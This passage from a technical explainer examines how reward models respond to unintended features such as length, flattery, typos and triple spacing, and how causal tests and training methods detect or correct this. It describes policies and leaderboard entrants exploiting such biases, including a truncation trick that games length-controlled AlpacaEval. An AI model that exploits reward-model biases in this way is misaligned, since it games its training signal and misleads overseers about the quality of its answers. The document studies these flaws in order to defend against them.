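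Disagreement among annotators is the other source of information. Suppose one annotator's choices depend on accuracy, clarity and flattery, and another's on accuracy, clarity and length. The features they share, accuracy and clarity, are the intended ones. Ng and colleagues prove that training can recover the shared part if each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of latent features and the weights vary enough between annotators. This requires at least as many annotators as latent features, so a representation with 640 latent features, the size of CausalRM's two blocks together, would need at least 640 annotators.

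The method also requires that every annotator care about every intended feature and that no unintended feature appeal to all of them. If all 640 annotators enjoyed flattery, the method would place it in the shared part along with accuracy.

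## Testing what a trained reward model responds to

Whatever method a developer uses, the trained reward model may still respond to features that the specification graph rules out. If the model matches the graph, changing an intended feature should move the score in a known direction, and changing an unintended one should have no effect. To check this, the developer has to measure how much each feature affects the score.

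### Why average scores mislead

The naive estimate of a feature's effect is the average score of responses that have the feature minus the average score of those that lack it. This difference also includes the effect of whatever tends to accompany the feature. Reber and colleagues give the example of negative reviews that contain more typos than positive ones. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will appear to reward positive sentiment. The naive estimate can also have the wrong sign, as it would for the earlier reward model that penalises padding but gives longer answers higher scores on average.

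The designer needs to measure responsiveness, defined earlier as the average difference in score between versions of a response with and without the feature. Statisticians call this the *average treatment effect* (ATE). The average can cover all responses, only those that lack the feature, or only those that have it. A policy that learns to flatter probably starts from mostly answers without flattery, so the average over those answers is the best guide to its incentive to flatter.

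A language model can write the missing version of each response, but, as with training pairs, it tends to change more than the feature.

### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), the method of Reber and colleagues, corrects for these side effects with a second rewrite. For each response, the tester

1. asks a language model to switch the feature and change nothing else;
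2. asks it to switch the feature back in the rewritten version;
3. scores both rewrites and subtracts the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.

Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that gives the feature the value w. The difference for a response that has the feature is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

and for a response that lacks it,

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

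The average of these differences estimates the ATE. The score of the original response does not enter the calculation.

In one test, the feature was whether a film review begins with a vowel. One review began with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so RATE's estimate for this review is zero.

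Suppose tidying always adds c points. A single rewrite then overstates the feature's effect by c for responses that lacked the feature and understates it by c for those that had it. These errors cancel only if the two groups are the same size and equally untidy.

### What the tests found

Reber and colleagues ran the vowel test on many reviews. In the reviews that began with a vowel, they added typos to a growing share of the words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. They then treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and strengthened the link between length and sentiment until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE's remained stable.

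On three published reward models (FsfairX, ArmoRM and one from the company NCSOFT), the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. In eight randomly chosen examples from the paper, scored by ArmoRM, a longer answer appears to gain 0.014 points by the naive method, 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with RATE. Eight examples are too few to establish the true effect, but the same scores support different conclusions depending on the comparison.

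NCSOFT designed its model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including a bias towards length. RATE suggests that the improvement on length was smaller than it appeared and that the new model may penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. However, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality reward models.

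Researchers can also compare a measured effect with human preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to make pairs that differ in one feature, then asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that differed in vagueness or jargon, but on only about 15% of those that differed in list formatting. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did. A designer who used human choices as the standard might accept an arrow from flattery to reward that the specification forbids.

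### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, RATE is correct on average and its error shrinks as the sample grows. One assumption is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter instead adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. If a reward model scores answers with bullet points one point higher and ignores length, RATE will estimate the effect of length as one point instead of zero.

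The other assumption is that unintended changes add to the score without interacting with the feature. Suppose a reward model gives a point for length only when an answer has no typos, and half of the original answers have typos. The true average effect of length is half a point. The rewriter corrects every typo, so RATE reports a full point.

RATE also needs the rewriter to switch the feature back successfully. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o turned a helpful summary of treatments for anxiety into "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this helpful again, it requested more details, because the first rewrite had deleted the information it needed. The original scored 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the second rewrite 0.040. RATE therefore estimates that helpfulness slightly lowers the score for this response.

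Automated checks catch only some of these failures. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, notes that a rewrite can pass its checks and still alter the content being evaluated or introduce other changes. A developer who has already trained a reward model on rewrites, as Srivastava and colleagues do in CROME, should test it with a different rewriter, because otherwise the test may contain the same errors as the training data.

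### Changes that should not matter

Another kind of test only checks whether a ranking stays the same after a harmless change. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench to create *reWordBench*, and tested ten reward models on it. Srivastava and colleagues used the same benchmark to test CROME. The table gives the accuracy of three of the ten models before and after six of the changes.

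| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random Twitter handle | 92% → 90% | 89% → 88% | 93% → 93% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and responses | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Replace letters with lookalike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Swap the answer formats of right and wrong maths solutions | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
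| Add "bad" comments to both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| Add "bad" to the right program and "good" to the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The maths result exposes a flaw in the benchmark. Every correct solution in the original data puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. A reward model could therefore identify correct solutions by recognising the box. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original data lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

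Preserving the ranking is a weaker requirement than having no forbidden arrow. A reward model that added five points for any "bad" comment would pass the test in which both programs have such comments, because the bonus would cancel. But a policy could gain the five points by writing the comments. Wu and colleagues focused on rankings because even a harmless-looking change, such as added quotation marks, can make a response slightly worse. They also found that some changes with little effect on accuracy drastically altered the scores.

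### Features nobody listed

All of these tests start from features that someone thought to check. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate the search for other features. A language model reads responses with their scores and suggests features that might explain the differences. Other models add each feature to existing responses. The search keeps features that raise the score but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, judges undesirable, and then tries variations on them.

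The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The final test confirmed 10 of 17 candidates as features that raised the reward model's score but made the judge less likely to prefer the response. The strangest was putting three spaces between words. The search had started from a response with a typo, then moved to doubled words and then to extra spacing. On questions about politics, triple spacing raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, and the judge preferred the triple-spaced response only 2% of the time.

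The effect varied by topic, from a gain of 2.37 points when users sought support for a conspiracy theory to a loss of 3.68 on workplace emails. It averaged 0.07 points across all 20 topics, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed it.

The search found candidates in only 7 of the 20 topics. In a separate test with planted biases, it did best when some sampled responses had the feature and others lacked it. It could therefore miss a feature that no current response contains but that a policy might learn to produce. It also compares rewrites with originals, so its estimates are subject to the single-rewrite error. Using three rewriters reduces this risk, but all three might still correct typos.

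*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose features directly from a pair of responses. A proposal passes if adding the feature to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that score. Training on the results of these tests increased the share of proposals that passed from 32% to 48% for FsfairX and from 27% to 41% for a small Skywork model. More than half of the proposals still failed, so plausible explanations of a score also need to be tested.

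A search can also examine the labels instead of the scores. *UNMASK* (2026) found that apologetic refusals in the safety part of RewardBench 2 predict the label with an odds ratio of 161. A reward model could do well on that part by detecting apologies, so high accuracy would not show that it recognises safe answers.

### What it means to change "length"

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with obesity. Hernán and Taubman point out that lowering people's body mass index through exercise may affect mortality differently from lowering it through liposuction. They conclude that a causal claim about obesity is meaningful only if it specifies the intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this requirement would stop epidemiologists from studying states such as obesity as causes at all. In a reply to their critics, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016)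 add that nobody has made clear what counts as a well-defined intervention.

Length raises the same difficulty. A rewriter can lengthen an answer by repeating a point, adding an example or hedging every claim, and a reward model may score these differently. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer "but change *nothing* else", which is impossible to do literally because any added words have some content. Sometimes the feature does not apply to the text. When they asked for negative sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewritten question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

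Data from Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy show how much the wording of the instruction matters. Ending a response with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by 0.96, 0.93 and 0.88 points with the three rewriters. Replacing short lines suited to TikTok with long bullets or paragraphs raised it by 6.37, 0.27 and 0.99 points. The second instruction lets each rewriter decide what to write, so its three figures measure three different interventions.

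A node labelled "length" or "helpfulness" is incomplete without the instruction used to change it. If two reasonable instructions give effects of opposite sign, the designer should split the node, for example dividing length into repetition and added examples, and decide on each arrow separately. The instruction also determines whether the test measures a direct or a total effect, so it may have to hold readability fixed, as the training pairs do.

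### An audit

Before testing, the designer should decide how large an effect can be and still count as zero. One way is to work back from the policy's training objective, under which a feature that adds δ points multiplies a response's probability relative to its twin without the feature by e^(δ/β). With β = 0.1, keeping that factor below 1.5 requires an effect smaller than about 0.04 points. The reward model then passes the test for a forbidden arrow only if the effect's whole confidence interval lies between −0.04 and 0.04. A statistically insignificant effect is not enough, because the sample may simply have been too small.

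If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of one point, a 95% interval of ±0.02 requires about 9,600 pairs. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that rate, that many pairs would cost about $23 per feature.

The following audit of the factual assistant uses invented results.

| Feature | Predicted effect | Change | Measured effect | Decision |
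|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | + | Swap the final answer, using an answer key | +1.40 ± 0.02 | Accept |
| Completeness | + | Delete one requested item | +0.05 ± 0.06 | Test more pairs |
| Readability | + | Merge or split sentences | +0.01 ± 0.02 | Add training pairs that differ in readability |
| Length | 0 | Repeat points, keeping readability equal | +0.01 ± 0.02 | Accept |
| Flattery, user states an opinion | 0 | Add or remove praise | +0.30 ± 0.02 | Add ties for these prompts |
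| Flattery, no opinion stated | 0 | Add or remove praise | −0.30 ± 0.02 | Add ties for these prompts |

Each effect is for having more of the feature. For correctness and completeness, a language model doesn't need to restore lost information, because the original answer already contains it. Flattery has two rows because a single average could hide its effects.

Before retraining, the developer should read some of the pairs and repeat any failed test with another rewriter, because the rewrites themselves may have caused the failure. After retraining, the developer should test every row again, because the model may now respond to length instead of flattery. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a measured effect influences the behaviour of a trained policy, so the developer should also repeat the audit on the policy's own responses as training changes them.

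## Features placed on the wrong side of the graph

A reward model can pass every check in such an audit and still train a policy badly, because the audit assumes the designer's graph is correct. The designer may have forbidden the reward model from responding to a feature that sometimes matters, or left a feature that a policy can exploit out of the graph.

### Length as padding and as a by-product

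An answer can be long because its writer padded it or because it covers everything the user asked. The designer of the factual assistant doesn't want padding to affect the score, but a word count doesn't separate padding from content.

The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, which several of the papers above report, shows what can go wrong. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat length as an unwanted mediator between the choice of model and the AI judge's verdict. They ask how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's, and fit a logistic regression:

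P(model wins) = σ(a + b · tanh(d/s) + c · g)

Here, a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of d, and g is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. Setting d to zero and averaging the predictions over the benchmark's 805 instructions gives the adjusted win rate, which estimates a controlled direct effect.

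The adjustment makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

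However, the regression has no term for completeness, so it can treat the value of a complete answer as a bias towards length. Suppose a judge ignores length. On half of the instructions, the model and the baseline give equally long and equally good answers, and each wins half the time. On the other half, the model covers points that the baseline leaves out, so its answers are longer and win 90% of the time. The model's raw win rate is 70%. Unless the difficulty term happens to separate the two halves, the regression attributes the model's whole advantage to length and gives an adjusted win rate of about 50%, which removes the credit for thoroughness even though the judge had no length bias.

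This also affects how to interpret the GPT-4 Turbo test. Asking for detail raised the model's adjusted rate by 1.6 points, while asking for concise answers lowered it by 8.1. Dubois and colleagues count both changes as a weakness of the measure. But if the concise answers left out something useful, a good measure should give them a lower score.

The estimate also requires that the model write some answers about as long as the baseline's, a condition called positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model's answers are all far longer, tanh(d/s) is close to 1 for nearly every instruction, and the regression can't separate b from a. Because Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of b, the regression tends to attribute the difference to the model rather than to length. This may explain why one model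 in the *Anchored Preference Optimization* experiments had a surprisingly high adjusted win rate after training lengthened its answers by an average of 1,883 characters. The paper suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers until the lengths overlap.

The best remedy is to split the length node, as in the audit, into padding and words that add content the user asked for. If an evaluation can't measure the two separately, it should at least report raw win rates alongside adjusted ones. When Liu and colleagues used RRM to pick the best of 64 responses, the adjusted rate rose from 40.52% with an ordinary reward model to 62.82%, while the raw rate rose from 57.62% to 63.03%. The gain in the raw rate is smaller but more convincing, because the judge tends to favour long answers and the responses RRM picked were 41% shorter.

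### Features that matter only in combination

Some features look spurious because they don't determine the label on their own. Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to distinguish these from irrelevant features. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, among cases that have both. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among cases that have neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, while the word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

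One of their artificial tasks shows why correlation is a poor guide here. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers, and the label is 1 if the first two numbers match, but the label is reversed if the sequence contains a 2. In balanced data, the presence of a 2 has no correlation with the label, yet nobody can work out the label without checking for it. A designer who removed the arrow between the two because their correlation was zero would make the task impossible.

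Refusal is a feature of this kind for a reward model, because "I can't help with that" is a good reply to a request for a nerve agent but a bad reply to a request for a bread recipe.

Joshi and colleagues tested two common corrections on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They compared an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had planted, with a necessary one, the share of words the two sentences have in common. After balancing the labels, they trained models on examples with a feature and tested them on examples without it, and vice versa. The exclamation marks made little difference. But models trained only on sentences with many shared words did poorly on sentences with few, even though word overlap had not predicted the label in training. They then erased each feature from the models' internal representations. Erasing the exclamation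 marks had little effect, while erasing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group of examples.

Testing is also harder, because checking that a model doesn't treat a feature as sufficient means holding that feature fixed and changing something else, which introduces new difficulties. On sentence pairs with high overlap where the second sentence did not follow from the first, the same model was right 56.2% of the time on one test set and 93.6% on another. The harder set used constructions that were rare in the training data, so its result doesn't measure reliance on overlap alone.

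Joshi and colleagues offer no training method for necessary features, though they expect larger language models to handle these features better because they have learned more constructions. A designer can give the combination its own node, such as "refusal that suits the request", and collect comparisons between a refusal and a helpful answer for both harmful and harmless requests.

### Rules that misclassify a whole group

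RRM treats any response feature that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact, which spares the designer from listing them. But abuse and plain falsehoods are bad under any prompt, so this rule classes them, like bold type, as artefacts.

The mistake affects two kinds of added pairs. Two off-topic responses are labeled a tie, even if one is polite and the other is an insult. A pair with only one on-topic response is labeled a win for that response, even if annotators rejected it in the original comparison, which is the case in four of the eight mixed pairs for each prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected responses are still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote them for that prompt. But their training data include 26,874 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where a response may have been rejected because it was harmful.

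Three teams have compared RRM with an ordinary reward model on the safety part of RewardBench, with conflicting results.

| Experiment | Reward model | Ordinary | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 77.48% | 74.70% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 69.30% | 73.13% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 89.73% | 80.95% |
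| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 83.24% | 68.92% |

Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the original comparisons and a different penalty for ties, so the large losses they found may not carry over to the original RRM. The harm is also avoidable. CROME, too, labels responses to unrelated questions as ties, yet Srivastava and colleagues report safety accuracies of 87.14% for its pairwise version and 84.05% for its Bradley–Terry version. CROME's other pairs, in which one on-topic answer is worse than the other in a single intended feature, probably counteract the ties. Developers using RRM could add similar pairs for abuse and falsehood, and screen out ties between a harmful response and a harmless one.

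CARP has trouble with safety because a good refusal has little in common with a harmful request, so the decoder's error is high. For the 2-billion-parameter reward model, CARP multiplied the difference in error by 32,000 before adding it to the score gap. If a preferred refusal's error is only 0.004 higher than the rejected response's, training treats the refusal as though it were 128 points further ahead. The penalty for misranking it is then almost zero, and the reward model learns almost nothing from the annotator's choice.

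Lu and colleagues therefore switch the term off when the preferred response's error exceeds the other's by more than a threshold. The ordinary 2-billion-parameter model had a safety accuracy of 83.24%. CARP reached only 65.68% with a threshold so high that the term almost never switched off. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 raised accuracy to 79.05%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

We can't tell from a large difference in error why annotators preferred the response that strayed from the prompt. It may have been a proper refusal or a rambling answer that flattered them. CARP is supposed to correct the preference for rambling, flattering answers. A switch that depended on whether the request was harmful would separate these cases.

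### Arrows that depend on the task

Suppose users want summaries of about 100 words and stories of about 1,000. Adding 100 words to a 300-word response makes a summary worse and a story better. A graph that gives length a single fixed effect on the score would be wrong for one of the tasks, and a graph with no arrow from length to the score would be wrong for both. Length-controlled AlpacaEval has the same limitation, because it fits one length coefficient per model and applies it to every instruction.

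The designer can instead use a node for the distance between a response's length and the length the task calls for. The prompt has an arrow into this node because it determines the target length. Someone still has to set the targets, and prompts such as "tell me about Rome" don't imply a particular length.

Where no single node works for every type of task, the designer needs a separate specification for each type, which makes testing more expensive. At the sample size and price worked out for the audit, checking one feature across ten tasks would take about 96,000 pairs of rewrites and cost about $230. Deciding where one task ends and the next begins is a much bigger obstacle than the cost.

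### Letting a language model name the features

CROME uses a language model to list the intended features, which form part of the specification. The list may omit a feature that matters or include one that the designer would reject. People can also easily include a questionable feature when they write the list themselves. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, researchers told a language model to make answers "clearer, more correct, and more engaging", but the designer of a factual assistant might well consider engagement an unintended feature. Training on the revised answers raised a Llama-3-8B model's score on a general benchmark from 41.45 to 49.10, but the overall score doesn't show whether making answers more engaging helped.

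Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, unlisted unintended features add little error to the learned reward, because the error grows only with the logarithm of their number. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the listed features, so it does not cover cases where the language model omits an intended feature.

CROME's filter can also increase the share of wrong labels in its training data. It keeps the generated pairs whose labels an ordinary reward model disagrees with or is unsure about, since those are the most useful for training. Suppose 5% of the generated labels are wrong, and the ordinary model confidently identifies the better answer in 80% of pairs, whether or not the label is right. The filter then keeps 20% of the correctly labelled pairs and at least 80% of the mislabelled ones, so at least 17% of the remaining labels are wrong. CROME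 verifies its pairs before filtering, which should lower the initial error rate but doesn't stop the filter from raising it.

A designer should therefore edit the list of features before generating any pairs, and check a sample of labels after the filter has run. Checking the labels only before filtering would make the data look much cleaner than they are.

### Omitted features and measured proxies

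According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several forms. The causal form is the failure described earlier, in which a measure correlates with the goal but raising the measure does not advance the goal. If a designer measures correctness by counting citations, the policy can add citations to a wrong answer, and an audit that uses the same count would show an improvement.

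Leaving a feature out of the graph causes a related problem, which correcting the other features can make worse. Suppose that quality, length and bold type vary independently across responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that

score = quality + length + 0.5 · bold type

Picking the best of 16 responses raises quality and length by an average of 1.18 standard deviations each, and bold type by 0.59. If the developer removes length from the score, selection raises quality by 1.58 and bold type by 0.79. The correction is worth making because it improves quality. But the increase in bold type also grows by a third, since length no longer affects which response wins, and a developer who tested only for length would miss this.

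AlpacaEval's history includes both kinds of failure. Its designers randomised the order of the two answers but didn't control for length or style, because people had shown similar preferences. Dubois and colleagues write that once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit these biases far more than human preferences would explain. Their correction for length could also be exploited. They took a set of GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's at about the same length, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and gave an adjusted rate of 25.9%. The penalty on the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%.

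Two of the 2025 results described earlier fit the same pattern. Penalising mentions of nationality moved the signal into tone, and correcting a bias towards length may have led a reward model to penalise complexity.

No list of features will be complete (few designers would have thought of triple spacing), so the developer has to keep looking for missing features after finishing the graph. The most useful place to look is the policy's output after each correction, because a newly exploited feature will become common there. The developer also needs a measure of quality that was not used in training, such as an answer key or a panel of experts, and can stop optimising when scores on that measure stop improving.

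### Constraints that leave everyone worse off

Enforcing a plausible graph can also do more harm than the influence it removes would have done. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study a hypothetical college that sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and the score. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing applicants' race not change their average chance of admission.

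In the college admissions example, this reasonable-sounding rule forces the college to hold a lottery, giving every applicant the same chance of admission. For the applicants with the best chance, that chance must equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been in the other group, with whatever scores they would have had there. The average can equal the maximum only if everyone included in it has the maximum chance. If any score was possible, everyone in the other group must therefore have that chance. Applying the rule to the remaining applicants then gives them the same chance too. Forbidding only the path from race through opportunities and test scores to admission has the same result.

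Suppose 200 people apply for 100 places, and half the applicants are from a disadvantaged group. In that group, 40 applicants have high scores and 60 have low ones. In the other group, the numbers are reversed. High scorers graduate 80% of the time and low scorers 40%. A lottery admits about 50 students from each group, and 60 of the 100 graduate. The college could instead admit all 40 high scorers and 15 low scorers from the disadvantaged group, along with 45 high scorers from the other. It would then have more students from the disadvantaged group (55) and more graduates (74).

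Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for several causal definitions of fairness. Under fairly mild conditions, and for almost every distribution of applicants, everyone who values graduation and is neutral about or favours diversity would prefer some other policy to one that satisfies the definition. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) supports this criticism with an example in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness seems unfair.

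One reply is that the theorem does not apply to everyone. Someone who thinks race should never affect admission, whatever the consequences, could still prefer the lottery.

Another reply concerns the causal model. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the lottery isn't necessary if a change of race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, because the college could then use a different cut-off for each group. They consider such a uniform shift unlikely. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) defends counterfactual fairness against a different criticism, but includes a relevant example. A model with a uniform shift and one in which the shift varies from person to person can predict identical experimental results. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the data whether fairness requires a lottery or allows a useful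 admissions policy. Silva takes this as a reason to state counterfactual assumptions openly and treat them as provisional.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather include the preference for diversity in the college's utility function and then choose the policy with the highest expected utility. That approach also needs causal knowledge, because the college has to estimate the effects of its decisions. The college also has to find out how much people value each outcome.

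For a reward model, the closest equivalent to the lottery is full invariance to a feature such as length. If only a constant score satisfies that constraint, best-of-N sampling picks a response at random. A milder alternative is an adjustable length penalty. Before enforcing full invariance, the developer can train a policy with each approach and ask users which one serves them better.

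## Hidden causes and graphs the data cannot tell apart

User tests like these compare finished systems, so they don't show whether annotators chose long answers because of their length or because of something that tends to accompany length. The preference data, where a designer would normally look, may not show this either, because two labelling graphs with different arrows can predict exactly the same labels.

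### Two graphs, one set of labels

Liu and colleagues prove this for the arrow from artefacts to the label. In their example, the probability that the first response wins is

σ(b · S + a · A + c)

where S is how much better the first response suits the prompt, A is how much more of the artefact it has, and a, b and c are constants. The arrow exists if a is not zero. If S and A are perfectly correlated, A is just a rescaled copy of S, so a reward model can move weight from one to the other without changing any predicted probability.

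Suppose the preferred answer in every pair exceeds the other by as much in length as in quality, in standardised units. One reward model gives 2 points per unit of quality and nothing for length, while another gives 1 point per unit of each. Both produce the same score gap for every pair in the data, so more data of the same kind would not help choose between them. But padding an answer by one unit of length raises its score by 1 point under the second model and leaves it unchanged under the first.

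Quality and length rarely correlate perfectly, and any comparison in which they diverge gives some information about their separate weights. Such comparisons become rarer as the correlation ρ rises. For a weighted sum of two exactly measured features, the number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.9 requires about 5 times as many comparisons as a correlation of zero, and 0.99 requires about 50 times as many.

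### When labels reveal an effect

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which preference labels do have a causal interpretation. They treat each comparison like a treatment in a medical trial, with the label as its outcome. L(x; y, y′) is the label an annotator would give to prompt x with responses y and y′, whether or not they ever see that comparison. Three assumptions connect these potential labels to the recorded ones:

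- *Consistency* means that the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to the comparison as recorded. It fails if some annotators saw bold type where others saw asterisks, and the data don't show who saw which.
- *Unconfoundedness* means that how annotators would label a comparison is independent of which comparisons they receive.
- *Positivity* means that every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing.

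Together they imply

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

so the average label in the data is also the average label that people would give if a researcher chose the comparison. Applying the inverse of σ to that average gives the difference between the two rewards.

This isn't much use for text in this form, because almost every possible answer is missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore restate the requirements in terms of features. *Latent sufficiency* means that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of features, some depending on the prompt alone and others on the prompt and response together. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of feature values can occur. A developer can then predict the label for an unseen comparison from the average label of comparisons with the same feature values.

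Both conditions are hard to meet. Sufficiency fails if the set leaves out a single feature that affects the reward. Latent positivity fails if some combination of features never occurs, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that answers are rarely both complete and succinct. Nobody could use a dataset with no such answers to separate a preference for completeness from a preference for length. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so a reward model might still generalise without them, but the missing information would have to come from another source.

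### The cost of correlated features

To measure what happens when latent positivity nearly fails, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following and other qualities. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three-quarters of the instruction-following score. They then used this rule, which has none of the hidden biases of real annotators, to label the comparisons.

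They drew four training sets of 15,000 comparisons and varied the correlation between one response's lead in truthfulness and its lead in instruction following across the sets. The reward models saw only the text. In every comparison in the shifted test, one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column below gives the share of training pairs in which the two features would favour different responses, calculated with the paper's formula for normally distributed leads, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

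| Training correlation | Features disagree | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy on data like the training data fell by less than two points, while accuracy on the shifted data fell by almost seven. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the 0.6 row is closest to what a developer would get by using the dataset unmodified. Some of the gap between the last two columns arises instead because the features' contributions partly cancel when the features disagree, which leaves a smaller difference in reward and a harder choice.

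Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem that unlimited data could in principle solve, because every combination of features still occurs. But the reward model would also have to measure both features well. If its measure of truthfulness were noisy, it would still use instruction following as a substitute, as in the earlier example with length and content.

### Annotators' aims

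Ordinary data collection easily violates unconfoundedness. Chatbot users often write the prompt and then choose between the answers, so their goals affect both the prompt and the choice.

HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, is an extreme case because the annotator's aim always matches the type of prompt. In one part, annotators asked for assistance and judged how helpful the answers were. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the answers were. Siththaranjan and colleagues later added synthetic labels for how each comparison would have turned out under the other aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the aim matched the prompt type, from always to half the time, at which point the two are unrelated.

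They compared three reward models, all of which received the annotator's aim. The *base* model takes the aim as an extra input. The *multihead* model computes one representation of the text and passes it to a separate output head for each aim. The *adversarial* model adds a network trained to predict the aim from the representation, and uses gradient reversal to train the representation to prevent that prediction. The table gives accuracy on comparisons in which aim and prompt type don't match.

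| Matching share of training data | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When aim and prompt type always coincided in training, all three models stayed below 55%. The same adversarial model reached 68.4% on matching comparisons, equal to its best result in the experiment, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have missed the problem.

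The adversary improved on the multihead model by 2.7 points when 80% of the training data matched and by 2.6 points at 90%. It added less than a point at 50%, where there was no confounding to correct. At 100% it did slightly worse than the multihead model, because the training data had no examples of someone with one aim judging the other type of prompt.

These gains require developers to know each annotator's aim, and they usually don't. The adversary may also remove too much information, since a reward model can't score a refusal correctly without representing the type of prompt being refused.

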